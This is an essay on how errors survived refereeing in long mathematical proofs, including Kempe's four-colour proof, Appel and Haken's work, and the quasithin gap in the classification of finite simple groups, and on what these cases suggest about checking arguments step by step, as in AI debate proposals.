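# Errors in long refereed mathematical proofs and what they show about step-by-step human checking

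## The idea of checking a long argument in small steps

Decomposed checking means judging a long argument by splitting it into small parts and asking people to judge each part separately. Its appeal is that nobody has to understand the whole argument. The claim is that if the parts are small enough, people need to be reliable only on easy judgments, and the answer to the hard question follows from those judgments. Mathematicians have long worked in a similar way. They divide proofs into lemmas, experts read the proofs before a journal publishes them, and later authors build on the results. Yet some proofs that went through this whole process turned out years or decades later to have gaps, and some of the theorems were false.

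Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, rely on the claim when they want a person to supervise work too hard for that person to judge directly. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI systems take turns making short statements and that a human judge then decide which gave the most true and useful information. In one of their examples, a system called Alice states how many primes there are among the first 2³⁰ numbers (about a billion). The judge cannot recount them, so Alice must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is also false, and her opponent Bob points to that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After thirty halvings only one number remains, and the judge, who until then has only had to add and subtract,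 checks whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues argued that long sequential arguments can be treated similarly, with one system stating the conclusion of the first half and the other choosing which half to examine. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and they left it to experiment whether that holds with human judges.

Checking the prime count in parts works because, if the total is wrong, at least one part must be wrong too. The same is true of proofs. If a theorem is false, then some step in its proof does not follow or some result it cites is false, so a reader who judged every step and citation correctly could never accept it. Greiffenhagen (2023) also points out, in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, that a reader can in theory replicate a mathematical paper simply by reading it. Mathematics should therefore be close to the best case for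 step-by-step checking. Its failures there deserve more weight than its successes, because the successes might not carry over to looser arguments.

Even rare errors in single steps add up over a long proof. If an author errs on one step in a thousand, and the errors are independent, a proof of a thousand steps has only about a 37% chance of being free of errors. If a checker then catches nine in ten of the errors and the author repairs them, the chance rises to about 90%. These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the checker catching errors that the author missed. If both have the same training and find the same steps obvious, the second reading helps a good deal less.

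### How a proof is put together

A proof starts from definitions and axioms, which mathematicians accept without proof, and ends in a theorem. Along the way, its author usually proves several lemmas, smaller results used to prove the theorem. Ideally, every line follows from earlier lines or from theorems already proved.

Almost no research paper proves its results all the way from the axioms. In *Accepted proofs*, Granville (2023), a number theorist and journal editor, compares the published literature to a library from which authors quote what they need. The library now holds millions of articles. Some are flawed, and an author can misread a sound one or mistype the statement taken from it. Authors do not normally check the proofs of the results they quote in detail, as Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove observe at the start of their study of refereeing.

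Authors also leave steps out of proofs on purpose. A paper with every routine step written down would be too long for anyone to take in, so they write "it is easy to see that" and trust the reader to supply the rest. Which steps count as routine depends on the reader. Greiffenhagen notes that, as a result, a significant error may be hidden in one of these omissions.

A local check is a judgment that one step follows from the steps and results it cites, made without judging the whole argument. A failed check may reveal a gap or, more seriously, a false theorem. A gap is a step that the author asserts but does not prove, and the theorem may still be true. In 1952 Kurt Heegner published a solution to a problem about the class numbers of imaginary quadratic fields, but other mathematicians did not accept it as complete because it contained a gap. Alan Baker and Harold Stark gave complete proofs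 around 1967, and two years later Stark showed how to fill Heegner's gap. A false theorem is a published result that is untrue, so its proof cannot be repaired. In 1798 Adrien-Marie Legendre claimed that 6 is not the sum of two cubes of fractions. In 1865 Gabriel Lamé pointed out that (37/21)³ + (17/21)³ = 6, which anyone can confirm by hand.

Gaps in a proof range from trivial to fatal, and a reader often has to guess which kind they have found. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes a trial in which human referees graded AI-written solutions to research problems. Referees who were unsure how serious a fault was had to ask whether a specialist could fix it so reliably that nobody would need to review the correction. If so, the solution needed minor revision; if not, it needed major revision. Granville reports that journal referees do much the same when they write that they need not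 see a revised version. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it means that some corrections are published on a referee's prediction that they will work.

One response is to write a formal proof, which spells out every inference in a precise logical language so that a machine can check it. People or AI models write formal proofs in a program called a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle or HOL Light. The program's small core, the kernel, accepts or rejects each inference.

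### What a referee is asked to do

In refereeing, experts read a submitted paper and advise a journal whether to publish it. Greiffenhagen interviewed 87 journal editors and eight people who worked for publishers, and the process they described falls short of a step-by-step check. Most papers get one technical referee, because reading a proof is so laborious that editors see a second report as wasted effort. The American Mathematical Society's guidelines require the referee to be "reasonably convinced of the accuracy of the paper". Editors tended to say that a referee should ideally check every line, but that they accept one who recognises a standard technique and knows from experience that it will work. When Geist and colleagues surveyed 13 editors, only about half expected referees to check all the details of a proof.

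Responsibility for correctness stays with the author. One editor told Greiffenhagen that it was 100% the author's and also 85% the referee's.

The time referees spend fits the looser standard. The interviewees estimated that an average report took eight to ten hours, though some had spent fifty hours or more on a paper. Granville describes spending weeks on a 104-page submission that relied on several hundred more pages of recent work. He says he did not feel he had to check every detail, because he trusted the authors' technical skill. He argues, reasonably, that an expert knows which parts of a proof are standard and can spend the time on the new parts.

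The way proofs are refereed complicates the use of mathematics as a precedent for step-by-step checking. Usually one person reads a submitted proof selectively, guided by a sense of whether the whole is plausible. Nobody gives the steps to separate readers and collects their verdicts. When a refereed proof turns out to be wrong, either somebody checked the bad step and passed it, or nobody checked it. Only the first case counts directly against the claim that people can be trusted on small judgments, while the second is evidence about how much work checking takes and how referees usually read.

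### A false proof in three steps

Even a very short argument shows what a local check must cover. Let a and b be nonzero numbers with a = b.

1. Multiply both sides by a, then subtract b² from both: a² − b² = ab − b².
2. Factor both sides: (a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b).
3. Cancel the common factor a − b: a + b = b.

If a and b are both 1, the last line reads 2 = 1. Steps 1 and 2 are valid. Step 3 cancels the common factor a − b, which is allowed only when that factor is not zero, and here it is zero because a equals b.

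A reader who looks only at the last two equations sees an ordinary move from school algebra. To catch the flaw, the reader has to remember that the rule has a condition and check that condition against the opening line, "a = b". Suppose a checker receives step 3 without that line. A careful checker replies that the step is valid provided a and b differ. That reply is correct, but the error goes unnoticed unless another person compares the proviso with the start of the proof. A local check therefore needs the step, the exact conditions of any rule or result the step uses, and every assumption in force at that point.

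Checking a single step takes little work in three lines of algebra, but it can take a lot in research. Granville describes a common mistake that shows why. An author states an assumption near the beginning of an article and means it to hold throughout. Years later, somebody else quotes a theorem from the middle of that article, word for word, and applies it where the assumption fails. A referee who looks up the theorem will find that the wording matches. An expert may sense that the result should not hold so generally, but a newcomer would have to read the whole cited article to find out.

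The example is also easier than a real case in one respect, because readers can tell from "2 = 1" that the argument contains an error. A research proof normally ends in a statement that experts already half believe.

Errors can also arise when correct steps are combined. One lemma might prove that some prime number is even, and another that some prime number is odd. A proof that then uses a prime that is both even and odd is wrong, even though each lemma is correct. A checker who sees only one lemma at a time cannot find this error.

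### Questions to put to a failed proof

What a missed error shows about checking a proof in small steps depends first on who checked which parts, because a faulty lemma that no one read is different evidence from one that a checker read and misjudged.

Flaws also differ in where they occur. A flaw may lie inside a step, between steps, in a cited result, in the list of cases, or in the statement, where the author has proved something other than what the theorem claims. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), an evaluation of language models on mathematical conjectures, gives reviewers a very similar list of grounds for rejecting a proof: a false or unjustified step, circular reasoning, a missing case, an unmet hypothesis, and a proof of a weaker or different statement. It also tells them not to repair substantive gaps silently, a warning that would suit human readers, who routinely fill in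 omitted steps. Local checks are best suited to finding flaws inside a step, while finding circular reasoning or a missing case requires looking at how the parts fit together.

It also matters who found the error, how they found it, and whether the theorem survived. In Granville's experience, errors usually surface when another researcher applies the published result, deduces something false or suspiciously strong, and works backwards, rather than when somebody rereads the steps more carefully. If rereading had found most errors, that would favour more checking of the same kind.

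Granville helped find one such error. In 2003 Dan Goldston and Cem Yıldırım announced a major advance on the shortest gaps between primes. Their preprint gave the novel part of the argument in detail that readers could easily verify, but only sketched some technical lemmas, which people believed because similar statements were already in the literature. When Granville and Kannan Soundararajan tried to develop the method further, they found themselves with a proof that infinitely many gaps between primes are no larger than 16, which is close to the twin prime conjecture. This seemed too good to be true, so they retraced their steps and found a counterexample to one of the sketched lemmas, which held in low dimensions but failed in high ones. The error was therefore in a part that looked routine, and informal readers had concentrated on other parts. No journal had accepted the paper yet, so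 the episode isn't evidence against refereeing. The overall plan still worked, and Goldston and Yıldırım later found a correct version with János Pintz.

Nobody knows how common such errors are. Greiffenhagen cites a 1935 catalogue of 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians, and a former editor's half-joking estimate that half of all printed mathematics papers are flawed. Neither gives a usable error rate. Important papers get far more scrutiny than ordinary ones, so the famous cases don't represent the literature well, but they are the ones with a good record of who read what.

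Some long proofs held up when others rechecked them, or needed repairs that their authors were able to make. Referees spent seven years on the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest packing of equal spheres, and never fully certified it, according to *Machine-Assisted Proofs (ICM 2018 Panel)* (2018). Other proofs were accepted and later found to be wrong. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood showed that it was flawed.

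## The four-colour theorem: correct steps that could not be combined

The four-colour theorem states that any map on a flat sheet can be coloured with at most four colours so that countries sharing a stretch of border have different colours. Each country must be in one piece, and countries that touch only at a point may have the same colour. Francis Guthrie conjectured this in 1852. Arthur Cayley revived interest in June 1878 by asking a meeting of the London Mathematical Society whether anyone had proved it. Kempe, a London barrister who had studied under Cayley, published his proof the following year in the *American Journal of Mathematics*. The flaw is in its last case, but the proofs mathematicians accept today still follow its outline.

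### Kempe's argument

If the theorem is false, some maps need five colours, and one with the fewest countries is called a minimal counterexample. Four colours are enough for every smaller map, so Kempe planned to remove one country, colour the rest with four colours, and then find one of the four for the missing country. That would contradict the assumption that the map needs five.

The country to take out is one with at most five neighbours, and every map has one. The proof need only consider maps in which exactly three borders meet at each corner, because one can cover a corner where more than three meet with a small extra country, colour the new map and then delete the extra country. Let such a map have c corners, b borders and n countries, counting the outside as a country. Euler's formula gives c − b + n = 2. Each border has two ends and three borders end at each corner, so 3c = 2b.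 Together these equations give b = 3n − 6. Each border belongs to two countries, so the average country has 2b/n = 6 − 12/n borders, which is less than six, and at least one country must have five or fewer.

Call this country X. Once X is removed, the remaining map has a four-colouring. If X's neighbours use only three colours, X takes the fourth. The hard cases are when X has four or five neighbours that use all four colours.

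For these, Kempe invented what mathematicians now call a Kempe chain. A red-green chain, for example, consists of a red country and every red or green country that can be reached from it by crossing only borders between red and green countries. Interchanging red and green throughout the chain keeps the colouring valid, because every country that borders the chain from outside is blue or yellow.

The proof correctly handles the case where X has four neighbours A, B, C and D, in that order around it, coloured red, blue, green and yellow. If A and C are in different red-green chains, swapping the colours in A's chain turns A green and leaves red free for X. If they are in the same chain, that chain and X form a ring with B on one side and D on the other. B's blue-yellow chain therefore cannot reach D, so swapping its colours turns B yellow and leaves blue free for X.

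With five neighbours, one colour appears twice. Let A be red, B blue, C yellow, D green and E blue. If A and C lie in different red-yellow chains, or A and D in different red-green chains, one interchange frees red as before. Otherwise, A is linked to both C and D. The red-yellow chain from A to C cuts B off from D, so B's blue-green chain does not contain D. The red-green chain from A to D cuts E off from C, so E's blue-yellow chain does not contain C. Kempe therefore interchanged the colours in B's blue-green chain and in E's blue-yellow chain. This was meant to turn B green and E yellow without changing A, C or D, leaving blue free for X.

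### A map of nine countries on which it fails

Both of Kempe's observations about the last case are true, and either interchange is valid on its own. Doing both can fail, and a map of nine countries is enough to show this. In the table below, P, Q and S are the three countries that do not border X.

| Country | Neighbours | At the start | After B's interchange | After E's interchange too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
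| X | A, B, C, D, E | none | none | none |
| A | X, B, E, P, Q | red | red | red |
| B | X, A, C, P | blue | green | green |
| C | X, B, D, P, S | yellow | yellow | blue |
| D | X, C, E, Q, S | green | green | green |
| E | X, A, D, Q | blue | blue | yellow |
| P | A, B, C, Q, S | green | blue | yellow |
| Q | A, D, E, P, S | yellow | yellow | blue |
| S | C, D, P, Q | red | red | red |

At the start, the path A–Q–S–C is red and yellow and the path A–P–S–D is red and green, so this is Kempe's last case. B's blue-green chain is B and P, and E's blue-yellow chain is E and Q. Interchanging the colours in both chains at once turns P and Q blue, although they share a border.

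Doing the interchanges one after the other doesn't help. After the first, P is blue and links Q to C. The blue-yellow chain that contains E now runs E–Q–P–C, so the second interchange turns C blue. The colouring is valid, but X again has neighbours of all four colours. If the interchanges are done in the opposite order, D ends up blue. The map can still be four-coloured, with B, E and S in one colour, A and C in a second, D and P in a third, and X and Q in the fourth.

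Interchanges of the same two colours in separate chains never interfere. Kempe's two interchanges use different pairs of colours, but both pairs include blue, so the first interchange can change which countries belong to the second chain.

Drawing a dot for each of the nine countries and joining neighbouring ones gives the Fritsch graph. According to MathWorld's *Fritsch Graph*, it has the same structure as the corners and edges of a triangular prism with a pyramid on each square side, and no smaller example defeats Kempe's method. Gethner, Kallichanda and colleagues (2009), in *How false is Kempe's proof of the Four Color Theorem?*, programmed the method to see how often it fails. The outcome depends on the order in which the program takes the countries, so they ran it on all 362,880 orderings of the Fritsch graph. Most of their implementations failed on about 14% of the orderings. On the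 Soifer graph, which has one link fewer, every implementation failed on less than 2%. They also showed that, from some colourings of the Fritsch graph, doing the two interchanges in one order frees a colour while doing them in the other order does not.

A reader in 1879 who tried Kempe's method by hand on a few maps would probably have seen it work, and his paper gave little help in finding a case where it fails. Sipka, in *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem*, observes that Kempe's sixteen diagrams are simple and mostly illustrate definitions. None takes the argument through a map of any complexity, and nearly all of the reasoning is in prose.

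In 1890 Heawood published a refutation, a map in which B's blue-green chain and E's blue-yellow chain share a border, so swapping the colours in both chains turns two neighbouring countries blue. Heawood wrote, as quoted by Sipka, "Either transposition prevents the other from being of any avail." Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin found the same flaw independently in 1896. Kempe tried to repair the proof but could not.

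Heawood used Kempe's method to prove a weaker theorem, that five colours are always enough. The only hard case is a country whose five neighbours all have different colours, numbered 1 to 5 in order around it. A single interchange is always enough to free a colour for that country. If the chain of colours 1 and 3 that starts at the first neighbour does not reach the third, interchanging the colours along it frees colour 1. If it does reach the third, it separates the second neighbour from the fourth, so interchanging colours 2 and 4 along the chain that starts at the second neighbour frees colour 2.

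### Whether a checker could have found the false step

Three checkers could divide the last case between them. One would confirm that B's blue-green chain cannot reach D, another that E's blue-yellow chain cannot reach C, and the third that interchanging colours along a chain keeps a colouring valid. All three would be right, but blue might still not be free for X after both interchanges. On this reading, Kempe combined correct parts wrongly, and checking each part more carefully would not have exposed the mistake.

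A good reply is that the checkers never received all the parts. Kempe performs the second interchange after the first, so he also needs the statement that E's blue-yellow chain *still* avoids C after B's interchange. That statement is false in the nine-country map. A complete decomposition would include it, and a checker could then reject it, so Kempe's proof fits the rule that an invalid argument has a bad step somewhere.

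But someone has to write down the step claiming that the second interchange still works after the first. In the sentence Sipka quotes, Kempe performs both interchanges and describes A, C and D as "remaining unchanged". The chain containing E may include more countries after the first interchange than before it, but his wording doesn't show this. Splitting the sentence in the natural way would give two claims, one for each interchange, and both would be true. To add the missing claim, a checker would have to suspect that the first interchange could affect the second, which is most of what Heawood discovered.

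A mechanical rule could get the missing step written down without that insight. It would require authors, after every change to a colouring, to restate and prove again each fact they still rely on. Proofs would become much longer, and nearly all the added statements would be true and dull, so a human checker would find it hard to stay alert. The false one would also look plausible, and a checker who tested it on small maps would find that it caused no failure with fewer than nine countries. Writing the step down would have made it possible to find the error by a local check, but it's far from clear that a checker in 1879 would have found it.

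How one classifies Kempe's error depends on how one writes out the proof. Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, has described the error in two ways, both accurate. *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem* treats it as a set of cases missing from Kempe's list of the ways in which chains can run. *Formal Proof*, Gonthier's 2008 article, says that consecutive interchanges are not always possible. Anyone counting how often published proofs fail through a missing case, a false step or a bad combination would have to make a partly arbitrary choice about where to put Kempe's.

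### Appel and Haken's proof of 1976

The repair took 86 years. It kept Kempe's outline but used larger pieces of map in place of the single country with five neighbours. These pieces, called configurations, are groups of adjoining countries, each group surrounded by a ring of others. A configuration is reducible if no minimal counterexample can contain it. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every minimal counterexample contains at least one of them. If every configuration in an unavoidable set is reducible, no minimal counterexample exists and the theorem follows.

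Kempe's set consisted of single countries with two, three, four or five neighbours. It was unavoidable, but he had proved only the first three reducible. In 1913 George Birkhoff showed that a cluster of four countries with five neighbours each is reducible, so some larger configurations could be proved reducible even though a single country with five neighbours had not been.

Mathematicians prove a set unavoidable by discharging, a method Heinrich Heesch published in 1969. The average country has slightly fewer than six sides. Each country's score starts as its number of sides, and fixed rules then move fractions of a side between countries without changing the total. One rule gives a five-sided country a fifth of a side from each neighbour with more than five sides, so its score rises to exactly six if all five neighbours qualify. The average stays below six, so some country must end with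 a score below six. The proof lists every neighbourhood in which that can happen and shows that each contains a configuration from the set.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, completed such a proof in 1976. Their set had 1,834 configurations, which they later cut to 1,482. They used a computer to check reducibility because the number of cases grows very fast with the size of the ring, and a single configuration with fourteen countries in its ring can involve about 20 million. The runs took over a thousand hours, and different programs on different computers then repeated the check.

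Appel and Haken established unavoidability by hand. Gonthier explains in his report on the formal proof that they did so because computers were weak. To keep the rings small enough for the machines of the time, they had to complicate their discharging rules, which then needed manual checking. The checking covered some 10,000 cases, and the details filled more than 400 pages of microfiche. Haken's daughter, Dorothea Blostein, helped to check them.

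The best-documented error was in the part of the proof that people had checked, not in the computer programs that many critics distrusted. For his 1981 master's thesis at RWTH Aachen, Ulrich Schmidt went through about 40% of the unavoidability argument and found a significant error in the discharging procedure. Rumours spread that the whole proof had failed. In 1986 the editor of the *Mathematical Intelligencer* asked Appel and Haken to respond, and they replied in an article that the rumours came from a misreading of Schmidt's results. Their 1989 book corrected the error Schmidt had found and several more found by other people.

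This hand-checked part comes much closer to decomposed checking than ordinary refereeing does. It consisted of thousands of small, similar judgments, most of them independent of one another. The people making them got most right and some wrong, and Schmidt found a mistake when he rechecked part of the work. Supporters of step-by-step checking would expect this, although he found the mistake five years after the announcement and had covered less than half of the argument.

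The errors were also easier to repair than Kempe's. Gonthier points out that both the discharging rules and the list of configurations can be adjusted until every step succeeds. If a neighbourhood is missing from the list, the authors can add a configuration or change a rule, so the gap need not damage the rest of the argument. Kempe had no alternative to his last case for a country with five neighbours, so the error in that case broke the whole proof.

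### The proof of 1997 and its formal version

Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a simpler proof in 1997, with 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules. The rules are simple enough for a program to check unavoidability as well as reducibility, so people no longer had to work through thousands of cases by hand. Confidence in the theorem grew, but Thomas wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* (1998) that mathematicians still did not fully understand the result.

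Human readers now had to check both the written mathematics and whether the programs computed what it required. Gonthier argues in his 2008 article that running the same code again is weak evidence that a program is correct, because a repeat run cannot reveal a programmer's mistake. Separate programs are better evidence, though they can disagree. When Gethner and colleagues had five groups program Kempe's method independently, one group got a failure rate of 3.6% for the Fritsch graph, while the other four got about 14% on the same orderings. Gethner and colleagues attributed the differences to how the groups had written the program or calculated the rate.

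In 2000 Gonthier tried to write a formal proof that part of the 1997 code was correct, mainly to find out how far the methods for such proofs had progressed. He succeeded, but this proved only that the code met its specification, a precise statement of what it should compute. The specification might not have been what the rest of the proof needed, in which case a correct program and a correct written argument would not have fitted together. He concluded that the only remedy was to formalise the entire theorem. He finished in 2005, using the proof assistant Coq and with important contributions from Benjamin Werner, and later led the formalisation of the odd order theorem.

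Gonthier's account of the reducibility check also shows how the modern proofs avoid Kempe's mistake. The program first marks as good the colourings of the ring that extend to the configuration inside. It then looks for other colourings where, for every possible arrangement of chains outside the ring, some interchange leads to a colouring already marked good. It marks these too, and repeats until it finds no more. The argument may use many interchanges in a row, but at each stage it allows for every possible arrangement of chains again, so it never relies on a chain from one colouring surviving into the next. Applying this mechanical rule would have caught Kempe's error, and a computer can apply it consistently to 20 million cases.

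The formal proof runs to about 60,000 lines. Gonthier estimates that to know whether it proves the four-colour theorem, a reader needs to understand only about 200 of them, which define the real numbers and the terms in the statement. Coq checks the rest. A small change in those 200 lines can change the theorem. For example, the definition of neighbouring countries has to exclude those that meet only at a corner. Otherwise the statement would be false, since a map cut like a pie, whose slices all meet at the centre, would need as many colours as it has slices.

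The result also depends on the processor, the operating system, the compiler and Coq, particularly its kernel. Gonthier answers that none of these was made for the four-colour theorem. Many people use them for other work, so a fault has many more chances to be noticed than in a program written for one proof.

The huge computations were the easiest part for Gonthier to formalise and took a few months of part-time work, while the elementary geometry of maps took years. He had to prove that when a map is cut along a ring of countries, the whole map can be drawn in the plane exactly when both pieces can. This was much harder than he had expected, although cutting a map and gluing the pieces back together looks too obvious in a picture to need a proof.

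## The classification of finite simple groups: a proof announced with a case missing

In a master's thesis, one student rechecked 40% of the cases that Appel and Haken had checked by hand. The proof of the classification of the finite simple groups is too long for anyone to do the same. It fills over 10,000 journal pages, and more than a hundred mathematicians contributed to it, mostly between 1955 and 1983. Davies (2004), in *Whither Mathematics?*, calls it the only example so far of pure mathematics on an industrial scale. When the project's informal leader announced that the proof was finished, one of the main cases had no complete proof, and none was published for another two decades.

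### What the theorem says

A group is a collection of operations, such as the symmetries of a shape, in which doing two in a row gives an operation also in the collection and each has an opposite that undoes it. An equilateral triangle has six symmetries: three rotations, counting the one that does nothing, and three reflections. The rotations form a smaller group, called a subgroup. It is a normal subgroup because reflecting, rotating and reflecting back always gives a rotation. A normal subgroup lets mathematicians break a group into smaller ones, here of sizes 3 and 2. A simple group cannot be broken down this way, because its only normal subgroups are itself and the one containing just the operation that does nothing. Every finite group breaks down into simple groups, much as whole numbers break down into primes.

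The theorem lists all the finite simple groups. There are three infinite families: the cyclic groups of prime size, the alternating groups on five or more objects, and the groups of Lie type, most of which consist of matrices over finite number systems. The remaining 26 groups are called sporadic. The smallest has 7,920 elements and the largest, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³. Émile Mathieu found five of them in the nineteenth century, and other mathematicians found the rest between 1965 and 1975.

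Most of the difficulty is in proving that the list of finite simple groups is complete. If the theorem is false, some simple group is missing from the list, and it falls under a case that the proof left out or wrongly ruled out.

### How group theorists divided the work

The proof starts by supposing that the list of finite simple groups is incomplete and taking the smallest missing group, G. Any simple group that appears as a smaller piece of G must then be on the list. In 1954 Richard Brauer proposed looking at an involution, an element that, like a reflection, cancels itself when applied twice, and at its centraliser, the elements of G that commute with it. The centraliser is smaller than G and made of known pieces, and Brauer hoped to identify G from it. Walter Feit and John Thompson made the plan workable in 1963 with a 255-page proof that every finite simple group outside the cyclic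 family contains an involution.

In his 2018 progress report, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, Solomon describes the rest of the strategy as a box with four compartments. A group is of odd or even type, depending on whether it resembles matrices over a number system of odd or even size, and it is small or large. Every group is either of even type or not, and either small or not, so every group belongs in one of the four compartments. The proof could still have a gap if nobody finished the theorem for one compartment, or if its author proved it for slightly fewer groups than the compartment contains.

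Daniel Gorenstein, the closest the project had to a manager, set out a sixteen-step plan for the proof in the early 1970s. Solomon (1995), in *On Finite Simple Groups and Their Classification*, recalls that the plan was out of date in several important points within months, but that it gave younger mathematicians problems to work on. Davies says Gorenstein broke the problem into packages for research groups around the world, but Solomon, who took part, remembers people choosing their own parts. By a 1976 conference in Duluth, Michael Aschbacher, Geoffrey Mason and two pairs of collaborators had "staked their claims" to all the major pieces that remained.

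According to Solomon, individuals and seminar groups made serious efforts to read most of the papers that appeared between 1960 and 1975. But over the next five years at least 3,000 pages of dense preprints arrived, more than the field could absorb. Drawing on work by the historian Alma Steingart, Habgood-Coote and Tanswell describe in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* how reviewers handled long papers. Paul Fong, summarising a 260-page paper for *Mathematical Reviews*, wrote that he had "neither read nor followed all of the details". Gorenstein made a similar admission about a paper by John Walter, and told an interviewer who asked about it that the referee couldn't follow the paper either. Steingart attributes this to group theorists' reliance on the reputations of authors they knew.

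No one checked the whole proof. Gorenstein had the best overview of it, but in 1980 he could only estimate its length at between 5,000 and 10,000 pages, and in 1994 the first volume of a new version of the proof raised the estimate to between 10,000 and 15,000. A range that wide means that even the organisers had no agreed list of the papers that made up the proof. Specialists seem to have decided by consensus that the parts covered every case, and Habgood-Coote and Tanswell trace that consensus to conferences in Durham in 1978 and Santa Cruz in 1979.

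### The quasithin case

The missing case was the small groups of even type, known as quasithin groups. If a subgroup of G has size a power of 2 greater than 1, the elements of G that carry it to itself by conjugation form a 2-local subgroup. G is quasithin if it is of even type and no 2-local subgroup contains three independent commuting elements of the same odd prime order. The main method for large groups doesn't work without such elements, so quasithin groups required separate treatment.

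Mason announced a classification of the quasithin groups in about 1980 but never published it. Aschbacher explains in *Quasithin Groups* that only a few people had a copy of the typescript, which ran to about 800 pages, and that Mason distributed it slowly, section by section, so for years nobody realised it was incomplete. According to Solomon, Mason abandoned the nearly complete paper because he expected somebody to produce a new proof soon. David Goldschmidt had found a different method that Mason thought better than his own, and several people were using it with success.

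Gorenstein treated the quasithin case as settled. In a 1982 book, he dated the completion of the whole proof to February 1981. Wikipedia's *Classification of finite simple groups* dates his announcement to 1983 and attributes the mistake to his being misinformed about the quasithin proof.

In 1989 specialists noticed that Mason's typescript did not treat certain subcases. Aschbacher wrote a continuation that began where Mason's pages ended and assumed the results Mason said he had proved. He distributed it in 1992. In 1995 Solomon described the missing subcases as small and the gap as filled, though the combined manuscript still needed editing. Aschbacher, who had read Mason's part only superficially, was less confident. Even that part seemed to be missing lemmas, though he thought Mason could turn it into a proof with enough work. Aschbacher and Stephen Smith eventually wrote a new proof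 of the entire case and found no new simple groups. They published the proof in 2004 in two volumes totalling 1,221 pages.

Specialists knew for more than twenty years that the proof was unpublished, and for the last fifteen of those years that it was incomplete. Other mathematicians kept using the theorem. Aschbacher wrote in his 2004 survey, extracted in MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, that researchers had relied on it since about 1980, and that almost none of the major problems open in finite group theory before then remained open.

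No journal had received Mason's proof, so no referee had passed a bad step in it. Any paper that cited the quasithin theorem would also have passed a check of its own steps, because its conclusions did follow from the theorem. The failure was in keeping track of which parts of the classification proof existed. A register showing the state of each part would have helped, but someone would have had to decide how to describe 800 pages by a capable author who seemed nearly done. In 1995, two of the people best placed to judge still disagreed about the state of the manuscript.

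### A wrong number and a missing case

A much smaller error had a longer reach. It concerned M₂₂, one of Mathieu's five groups, which has 443,520 elements.

A cover of a simple group is that group with an extra layer of elements that commute with everything and cannot be split off. Mathematicians call a simple group of non-prime size, or any of its covers, quasisimple. The largest possible layer is the simple group's Schur multiplier. In 1966 Nicolas Burgoyne and Paul Fong published a calculation that the multiplier of the simple group M₂₂ has order 3. Two years later they corrected the order to 6. In 1979 Pierre Mazet showed that it is 12, the value mathematicians now accept.

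The multiplier of M₂₂ is cyclic, so there is one possible layer for each divisor of the multiplier's order. If the order were 3, the layer's centre could have order 1 (M₂₂ itself) or 3. A multiplier of order 6 adds centres of order 2 and 6, and one of order 12, the correct value, adds 4 and 12. Anyone who relied on the 1968 correction, which gave 6, therefore missed the last two groups.

The classification uses lists of this kind directly. As Solomon describes it, one half of the proof takes each known quasisimple group in turn and finds every simple group in which that group makes up nearly all of the centraliser of some element. If a cover is not on the list, nobody looks for the simple groups it might lead to. The people doing this work could handle every case they examined correctly and still miss others.

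Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon filled a gap of this sort in 2008, in a paper on simple groups whose centralisers involve covers of Mathieu groups. The usual account is that group theorists had left the case out because they had the wrong multiplier for M₂₂. This is plausible but may not be the whole explanation, because the paper's title also names covers of M₁₂, whose multiplier nobody had miscalculated. The new cases produced no new simple group.

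The correct value was in print before Gorenstein's announcement, but the gap stayed open for nearly thirty years. Papers that had used the old value were not corrected along with it, and nobody had a list of them. Zvonimir Janko, for example, used the old value in the title of his 1976 paper announcing the sporadic group J₄, which he described as containing the "full covering group" of M₂₂. A referee who checked that phrase against the literature of the time would have found that it agreed. The 1968 correction was also wrong, which counts against the argument that errors do little harm because experts can repair them.

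### Aschbacher's argument from repairable errors

Aschbacher (2005), in *Highly complex proofs and implications of such proofs*, accepts that nobody can write a very long and complicated argument without error, and asks whether such an argument is really a proof. He argues that the proof of the classification certainly contains errors, but that any particular error is very unlikely to be impossible to correct, so the theorem is very probably true. Feit had described the same attitude in 1983, when he reported that most experts expected only minor or "local" errors, none of which would lead to new simple groups.

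How small the chance has to be depends on the number of errors. If the proof contains N errors and each has a probability q of being irreparable, the chance that at least one is irreparable is at most Nq, whether or not the errors are independent. With one error every ten pages, a 10,000-page proof has 1,000 errors. If q is one in 100,000, the chance of an irreparable error is at most 1%. If q is one in 1,000, the bound is 100%, which is uninformative.

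Past repairs cannot show that q is small enough. If group theorists had found 300 errors and repaired them all, a statistician could conclude with 95% confidence only that q was below about 1 in 100. Even this conclusion would assume that the errors found were typical of those missed, and errors that are easy to notice may also be easier to fix. Aschbacher's confidence must therefore rest on an expert's understanding of why the methods work and why a local error does not affect the rest of the proof.

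Davies objects on similar grounds. He reports Aschbacher's view that the proof is robust because every gap found so far took only a moderate amount of extra work to close. Davies answers that replacing each faulty link found in a chain does not guarantee the remaining ones, and that even a web, in which many threads can break without harm, may still have a hole large enough for a fly to get through. The work on the quasithin case, which ran to 1,221 pages, is also hard to call moderate. But however hard a step is to repair, the theorem is false only if the classification missed a group, and the quasithin work did not find one.

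In 1982, Gorenstein gave a different reason for confidence. He wrote that so many people had worked on simple groups from so many directions that every important configuration must have come up often enough for someone to notice it. The strength of this argument depends heavily on whether they worked independently. If three people each have a one in ten chance of overlooking a group, and their oversights are unrelated, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. But if they work from the same wrong list, the second and third people add almost no protection. Many people could use the multiplier of M₂₂, for example, while all relying on one calculation.

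Shared expectations could have the same effect. *The Classification*, an account on the mathematician Mark Ronan's website, records the worry that somebody may have "disproved" a real group because they did not strongly believe it existed. Steingart also found an interview in which Solomon recalled that Goldschmidt once asked Thompson to suppose he had died and St Peter would not let him into heaven until he found the one group that everyone had missed. Thompson said he would have no chance of finding it.

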